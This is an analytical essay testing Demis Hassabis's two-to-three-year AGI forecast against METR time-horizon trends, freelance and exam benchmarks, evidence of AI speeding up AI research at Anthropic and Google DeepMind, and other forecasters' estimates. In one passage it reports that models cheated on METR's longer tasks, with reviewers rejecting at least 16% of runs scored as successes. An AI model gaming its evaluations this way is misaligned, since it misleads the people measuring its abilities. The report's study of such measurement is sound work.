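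Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary methods, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. Hassabis cited it at Davos as a way to discover new knowledge, but the user still has to supply the problem and a way of scoring the candidates. He also told Y Combinator that today's systems might be able to invent a game like Go if a brilliant enough person used them. By his own definition that wouldn't count as AGI, because the person would be providing the missing ability. AI systems have become better at solving hard problems, but there is little public evidence of similar progress in choosing which problems to work on.

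### Larger models or new ideas

Hassabis stands between those who expect larger models and more reinforcement learning to be enough and those who think the field needs a new approach. In September 2025 his bet was that one or two breakthroughs were still missing, and he expected them over the next five years or so. He still leaned that way in January 2026. In April he put the odds at even when speaking to 20VC, which was probably a considered estimate, because he gave Y Combinator the same odds that month. He has consistently said that large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Gemini, will be a key component of AGI, but he is unsure whether they will be the only one.

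The argument for scaling is that it has worked well so far. Hassabis said in January that existing techniques still had plenty of headroom, and in April that returns from larger models were "very substantial", though performance no longer came close to doubling with each generation. Some of the gaps may also persist because nobody has needed to close them. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that continual learning was missing for practical and economic reasons, and that companies would work harder on it if scaling stopped producing gains. Another replied that reinforcement learning cannot turn a model that began by imitating text into a continual learner.

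Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, which regularly resets a few little-used units in a network so that the network can keep learning. Oak Lab is aiming for a system with a trillion parameters. Until it demonstrates a system of that size, his confidence is hard to reconcile with the 46% that O'Neill and colleagues got from their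 best method, though they did not test his.

According to i-SCOOP's summary of its report on superintelligence, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that high-quality human text may run out later this decade and that current methods may hit diminishing returns before they reach AGI. The same summary describes continual learning as an evolution of today's approach, whereas Sutton wants to start from different principles, so much of the dispute is about how big the missing idea is.

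### Computing power

When 20VC asked about bottlenecks, Hassabis named computing power first. Laboratories need it to train larger models and to test new ideas. An algorithm that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so researchers have to test it "at a reasonable scale" before adding it to the main system. A company with many researchers and ideas needs a lot of computing power just for experiments.

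Scaling and invention therefore compete for the same chips, which Google also needs to run its models for billions of people. Hassabis told Y Combinator that no laboratory had enough spare capacity to build two different frontier models at maximum size. He also doubted that running AI would ever be essentially free, since people would use any extra capacity, for instance to run swarms of agents. He expected chip manufacturing to remain a limit for decades, even if energy became almost free.

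If someone found the missing idea in late 2027, a laboratory would still have to test it in models of several sizes, spend months on a full training run and check the result for safety. It could perhaps finish by October 2029, but finishing by October 2028 would be very difficult. A forecast of two to three years makes most sense if Hassabis thinks that the necessary ideas already exist, or that larger models won't need them.

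### What would have to change by 2028 or 2029

Hassabis's definition includes all human cognitive abilities, so an AGI would need every one of these missing abilities. Continual learning is the hardest to leave out, because he told Kantrowitz that learning was "synonymous with intelligence". He has asked for something deeper than data in a context window, so a model with fixed weights and excellent notes would fall short, even though it might satisfy most customers by 2028. To meet his standard, a frontier model would have to keep learning for months in ordinary use without losing its older abilities, and update beliefs that had become false.

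AGI would also have to be reliable enough not to make elementary mistakes when a question is reworded, and able to predict physical events correctly for much longer than a minute or two. Laboratories can measure these problems and work on them steadily, and could plausibly solve both within two to three years. Invention is the most doubtful ability, because Hassabis wants ideas on the level of Einstein's, and current training does not reward models for choosing questions.

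It is unclear whether Hassabis still counts physical abilities as part of AGI. At Davos he added "physical intelligence" to his definition, citing elite athletes, and said a system with all of these abilities was five to ten years away. That could explain why this estimate was longer than the one he gave on the panel the same week. Reports of the October profile mention only mental abilities. If he still includes physical intelligence, his forecast would require robots to match human athletes by October 2029. In 2025 he told the All-In audience that robotics was "still a little bit early".

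## What measurements of AI progress say about two to three years

If recent trends hold, by October 2028 AI agents will have an even chance of completing software projects that take a person more than a year. By October 2029, the end of Hassabis's range, they would have the same chance on projects that take a person eight years or more. A short forecast therefore looks reasonable for software. The measurements are much weaker evidence about memory, invention and the other abilities he considers missing, because most of the measurements use self-contained tasks with easily checked results.

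### How METR times AI agents

Most such projections rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article critical of the measure, quotes a group of forecasters who called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR gives each agent a time horizon, the length of task the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Agents usually work several times faster, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually spends well under two hours on a two-hour task.

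METR first times professionals it hires in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, not the two and a half that an ordinary average would give. Each agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers look for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

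Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The models of early 2025 completed almost every task that takes people under four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours, as METR explained in *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*. To find an agent's horizon, METR fits its results to a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. One way to write the curve is

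p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives horizons for higher reliability. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^k has to be 1/4, and for a 99% chance it has to be 1/99. If k were 1, a value chosen for illustration, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

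Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the figure from METR's data. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

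### Extending the trend to 2028 and 2029

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2023 it has doubled faster, about every 129 days, or a little over four months (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Doubling every four months multiplies it by 64 in two years and by 512 in three. Doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11 in two years and about 35 in three.

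The table applies these rates to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The growth columns count from October 2026, when Hassabis made his forecast. The horizon columns count from February 2026, when METR measured the model, and use 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months | Horizon in October 2028 | Horizon in October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
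| 4 months | 64 times | 512 times | 3,100 hours (a year and a half) | 24,600 hours (12 years) |
| 129 days | 51 times | 361 times | 2,200 hours (just over a year) | 16,000 hours (8 years) |
| 7 months | 11 times | 35 times | 290 hours (seven weeks) | 940 hours (under six months) |

The choice of doubling time matters a lot. By October 2029, the horizon in the fastest row is 26 times that in the slowest. Errors in the starting point matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, agents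 would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was. Cheating by AI models makes progress look faster than it was. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, according to Metavert.

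It is harder to know whether the current rate will last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Laboratories could run out of gains from these methods, or find another method as good. The seven-month row is a reasonable guess at what would happen if the gains ran out, because it averages over years with and without such a boost.

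### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and, at least before the November update, a computer could score almost all of them. Real projects often have vague goals, and the results have to satisfy other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

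The people METR times also come to each task with little background, so a task it rates at two hours is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time, having learned on the job. Today's models cannot learn on the job in the lasting way Hassabis wants.

Continual learning becomes more important as tasks get longer. Most people could do a two-hour task from written instructions, but in an 18-month project they would spend much of the second half using what they had learned in the first. The lack of continual learning could therefore slow the growth in horizons well before October 2028. But if agents did complete such projects, that would be good evidence that they could learn continually, or that searchable notes were an adequate substitute.

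A 50% horizon also doesn't show how unevenly a model performs on tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could not fix this by running the agent twice, because many of its failures would recur.

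Reliability may improve along with the horizon, because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the earlier example, where k is 1, the 99% horizon in October 2029 would be about 250 hours at the fastest rate in the table and about nine and a half hours at the slowest. METR has not measured the 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, so these figures only illustrate the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. They suggest that a system could complete half of all six-month software projects and still make mistakes in one out of every hundred day-long tasks, which Hassabis would probably not call consistent.

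The November update included early tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will change society more slowly than many expect, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. He had written that month, with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

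### Freelance projects and expert questions

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the original paper scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

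This is probably the best evidence for a short timeline, because it comes from paid work rather than exercises researchers made up. It also partly answers the complaint about tidy tasks, since a client's judgement of a finished product is less mechanical than a software check. A percentage can't keep multiplying by sixteen every year, but the odds (the number of successes per failure) can. The odds rose about 27-fold in roughly a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another year at that rate would bring the score to about 95% by the end of 2027.

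Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the projects that agents still fail may be much harder for them than the ones they can now do. Freelancers also work from a brief and leave once they deliver the product, so an agent could reach 95% without having to learn a client's business over several months or decide which project was worth doing.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best score they reported was 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though its use of tools may account for part of the gain. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on that version in October, according to Artificial Analysis.

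The exam has become less useful for forecasting as scores have risen, because a model that scores 74% can gain at most 26 more points. Its questions also have answers that the examiners already know, so it is a good test of expert knowledge, but a model with a perfect score could still make the elementary mistakes Hassabis complains about.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these projections assume that people will keep improving AI at about the same rate. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, could make progress much faster. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so the total would never exceed two years. But this pattern breaks if any step can't get shorter. If a training run always takes three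 months, every generation will take at least that long, and progress will settle at a fast but steady rate.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

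The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure drops to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so that the wider comparison understates them.

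METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" there. The first step of the loop therefore seems to be working, but a single measured increase in speed cannot show whether the speed will keep increasing.

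Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. In its more cautious public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR used the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

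Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

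In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude had only taken over 26% of the work from people, the company could have finished all of it about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would therefore also require AI to help a good deal with the work that people still lead.

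The amount of code has grown far more than the rate of progress. Each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). METR researcher Thomas Kwa and readers of his post about Anthropic discussed why research need not speed up as much. If coding takes half of a project's time and nobody can shorten the other half, researchers could finish only twice as many projects even if coding became instantaneous. One participant added that teams can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but that good ideas turn up about as often as before.

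Even a modest acceleration could account for Hassabis's new date. In May he gave 2030, plus or minus a year. The middle of 2030 is about 44 months after his October forecast. If the whole field worked 1.4 times as fast as he had assumed, it would make the same progress by June 2029, close to the middle of his October range. At twice the speed, it would take 22 months, until August 2028. He has not said that he reasoned this way, and he may have already allowed for some acceleration in May. The calculation also assumes that AI is good at speeding up work on the remaining problems, which is doubtful for invention.

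### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

However, Hassabis's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported no comparable acceleration in October, the same month he shortened his estimate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the research are becoming automated but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reports that the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

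A forecast date can move earlier without progress speeding up, because the date also depends on how much work remains. In May Hassabis said that several things he had expected later were already coming together, which is a judgement about how much work remains. Steady progress can also be very fast, as it would be with a constant four-month doubling time.

Hassabis may also have been thinking of other laboratories, since his forecast concerns when anyone will build AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken Google by the summer, and if Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, AGI would arrive sooner regardless of Google's progress. Hassabis could not have relied on METR's assessment, which was published about two weeks after the profile, but he could see the models Anthropic had released.

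Gemini 4 could be another reason. Hassabis praised its progress in August, and Gemini 4 Argon then scored above Google DeepMind's trend. The company credited the result to more computing power and organizational investment. A chief scientist could reasonably become more optimistic after seeing a strong model, even if he didn't think AI had built it. But one result above the trend is weak grounds for moving a forecast by more than a year.

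In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, seemed to contradict the October report. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Two days earlier, Faisal (2026) had reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Kavukcuoglu said on the company's podcast that AI agents now controlled part of its computing budget and chose experiments for the next Gemini model. The laboratory did not say how large that part was. Kavukcuoglu also insisted that full recursive self-improvement was still far away, according to Faisal.

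Much of the contradiction may come from different uses of the term. The News International uses it for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, and the October report already acknowledged some such automation. Google DeepMind had asked whether the whole process was moving faster. If agents run more experiments but researchers still need months for a full training run, the agents can contribute a great deal to a new model without much affecting its release date.

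Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, particularly if the agents had only recently received their own computing budget. The October report is the better evidence for now because it measured speed over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product releases. Google could release models more often simply because it had fixed the summer's delays.

If the October report is right, self-improvement at Hassabis's own company can't justify his forecast. He could still be right if Anthropic's acceleration is real and continues, or if ordinary progress is enough.

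### What the measurements show about his kind of AGI

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, so the slowest to develop will determine the date. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some necessary ability is a hundredth of the one for software, it would need 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level. At four months per doubling, that would take until about January 2029, which is within Hassabis's range. If the horizon were a thousandth, it would take until early 2030. At seven months per doubling, even the hundredfold gap would take until September 2030 to close.

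Catching up with today's software agents would not amount to AGI either, and nobody knows which horizon would. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to such extrapolations more generally. He argues that to say how fast AI is improving, researchers would need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature, and that no such scale exists. Hours of human work are a meaningful unit, but the step from one hour to two may be much harder or much easier than the step from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

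Lengthening the tasks that AI agents can complete could well get easier as the agents improve. Someone who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a year-long one, so agents that learned to plan and to correct their own mistakes might soon handle tasks of almost any length. Their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, would then grow faster than any exponential. METR tested a curve of that kind on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better. The horizon's growth has since accelerated, which is a reason to repeat the test.

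The measurements offer the least evidence about invention. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, and it had too few suitable benchmarks outside programming and mathematics to check. METR asked models to design new AI tests, which is closer to what Hassabis has in mind because the models had to come up with something worth measuring. They produced no useful designs, so there is no growth rate to extend to 2028.

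The figure could still rise quickly from zero, as the Remote Labor Index score did from 2.5%. METR can repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, long before anyone could run the Einstein Test properly. If its researchers were using AI-designed tests by the end of 2027, Hassabis's range would look much more plausible. If they still found none worth using, it would be hard to believe that a system able to match Einstein was less than two years away.

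## Other forecasts of AGI and the case against a short one

Researchers and forecasters barely responded to Hassabis's two-to-three-year figure. None of the main reports of the profile quotes a named expert answering it. Reporters instead compared his forecast with earlier statements by other people. 程 lists several, including one that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made on 24 September, four weeks before the profile appeared. Kanchwala compares Hassabis with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, citing a remark that was already 21 months old. Readers can find out who disagrees with Hassabis only by comparing separate forecasts, most of which are about a different event.

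### What other laboratory leaders expect

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028. He still gave it a 50% chance by 2028 when he repeated the forecast in 2023 and in December 2025. By December 2025 he was applying the date to "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional people such as Einstein, to take some years longer. Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so Legg's date does not support Hassabis's forecast, and Legg may well be the more cautious of the two.

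According to a report Kanchwala cites, Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away, which means January 2027 to January 2028. 程 gives 2026 to 2027 as his current estimate. Amodei's standard is nearly as demanding as Hassabis's, but a system could meet it without inventing anything on the level of relativity.

OpenAI's leaders have mostly talked about milestones other than AGI. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company a target of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These were targets rather than forecasts, and he gave no probability of meeting them. His colleague Greg Brockman thinks AGI may already be here under a looser definition.

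Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has repeatedly predicted that AI will overtake the smartest people this year or next. Hinton's longer forecast, of five to ten years, was for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2033.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, publishes its methods and revises its estimates every few months. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts three milestones:

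- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offered a simple way to date the Automated Coder. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so that u = 1 means it does not help at all. They assume that u − 1 doubles every d months. If the speed-up is u₀ today and has to reach u₁, the wait in months is

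d × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. These estimates imply about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is the figure for today's speed-up, which nobody knows well. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at a factor of 4 on average, although people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, starting from 4 gives a date of September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

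The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, earlier than Hassabis's whole range. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

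They tried several methods, and most gave dates in 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, with one in mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on METR's uncertain estimate and Anthropic's own figures. The group's own model also failed to predict the acceleration. Even with the most aggressive author's settings, the model's probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

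The group's estimates have moved at least as much as Hassabis's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. His median for the Automated Coder later reached late 2029, then moved up to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035 at the beginning of 2026. Ten months later, he and his co-authors all gave at least a 35% chance of AGI before 2028.

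### Expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms

Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers the panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

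The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047 as their median year. The question's wording may make these dates slightly later, since a system could exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it counted.

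The panel expects slow progress even on measures that can be checked soon. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. But in May METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Going from there to eight hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or six months at METR's recent rate. The experts also expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos nearly reached that before the survey closed.

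*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The equivalent date for machines fully taking over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

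*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such framing effects are a general weakness of surveys and warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be overrepresented. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, found that expected waits for human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades in fourteen months. The 2047 date is therefore poor evidence against Hassabis's forecast, particularly since the researchers gave it three years earlier.

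In December 2025, about 1,700 people on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had a combined median of October 2027 for "weakly general AI". This gives Hassabis's forecast only limited support, because the system only has to pass a handful of tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction doesn't come with a definition.

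### Which forecasts are about the same event

The table compares each event with AGI as Hassabis defines it.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Method | Same as Hassabis's AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 50% | Personal judgement | No, easier |
| Amodei | Better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not given | Personal judgement | Similar, without invention |
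| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not given | Company target | No, narrower |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | "Likely" | Trends and simulation | No, narrower |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% | Trends and simulation | Closest match |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | October 2027 | 50% | Combined forecasts | No, much easier |
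| Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Not given | Personal judgement | Impossible to tell |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | 50%, if before 2100 | Expert panel | Similar, limited to paid work |
| Grace and colleagues | Better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 50% | Survey | No, harder |
| Hinton | Superintelligence | 2031 to 2036 | Not given | Personal judgement | No, harder |

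Only Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the expert panel forecast something close to what Hassabis means by AGI, and their dates span more than twenty years. Most of the forecasts that seem to agree on 2027 or 2028 are of easier or narrower achievements.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project broadly agree with Hassabis, but the three forecasts are not independent. Amodei runs Anthropic, the AI Futures Project relied on METR's study of Anthropic, and Hassabis could see how good Anthropic's released models were. If Anthropic's progress stalled, all three would have less reason for their dates. They also have reasons to favour early dates. Amodei and Hassabis represent companies that need investors, while Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want governments and companies to slow AI down, which is easier to argue for if the danger is close.

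80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out. That seems right, and it applies to the 2050 estimate as much as to the 2027 ones.

### Researchers who expect a longer wait

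Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the most useful sceptical argument because they accept that AI is improving quickly. They question what fast progress on benchmarks implies. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, all three called advanced AI transformative and said they took recursive self-improvement seriously.

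Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks whose results a computer can easily check. Kapoor and colleagues argue that performance on open-ended work is falling further behind performance on these tasks. To measure the difference, they had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models and supporting software.

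If they are right, extrapolating from progress on checkable tasks will give a date that is too early for Hassabis's AGI, since original science is among the most open-ended kinds of work. The main question is whether skills that models learn on checkable problems carry over to problems without a clear answer. The rejected papers suggest that not enough has carried over yet. But they come from one early set of experiments, and a model can go from useless to useful within a year or two, as agents did on freelance projects. The gap can also widen while models improve at both kinds of task, so a "growing chasm" does not by itself mean that open-ended research will still be out of reach in 2029.

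Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organizations adapt slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. This argument is compatible with Hassabis's date, because AGI could arrive in 2028 and still take decades to transform the economy.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to work on world models, disagrees with Hassabis about the technology. 程 assembles quotations in which LeCun hopes, at best, to show within five years that researchers are on the right path. On that view, AGI is well beyond Hassabis's two to three years.

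One of LeCun's best-known arguments is that errors compound because language models produce text one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of a mistake from which the model can't recover, the chance of completing n steps without such a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, a model would complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time, but 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. Models would therefore almost always fail at long enough tasks, even if they rarely made a mistake at any one step.

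The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model "can't recover" from a mistake. A model that rereads its work and runs tests can repair many of its mistakes, so e is not fixed. The long rise in METR's time horizons is what one would expect if models were making fewer fatal mistakes. LeCun's other main objection, that a system cannot learn enough about the physical world from text, has held up better, and Hassabis shares much of it. Rich Sutton's view that an AI must keep learning from experience also overlaps with Hassabis's list of missing abilities. Hassabis disagrees with these critics mainly over how quickly laboratories can fill the gaps.

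Others reject the question of when AGI will arrive. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" lumps together unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to translation, and has been a marketing term since its invention. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers also dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says he doesn't know when AGI will come, and that today's benchmarks could not show whether it had, according to 程. These are good reasons to distrust a forecast of "AGI 2027" that doesn't define AGI, but they are weaker against a forecast of a specific ability, such as an AI good enough that a company would replace its programmers with it.

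### How past forecasts turned out

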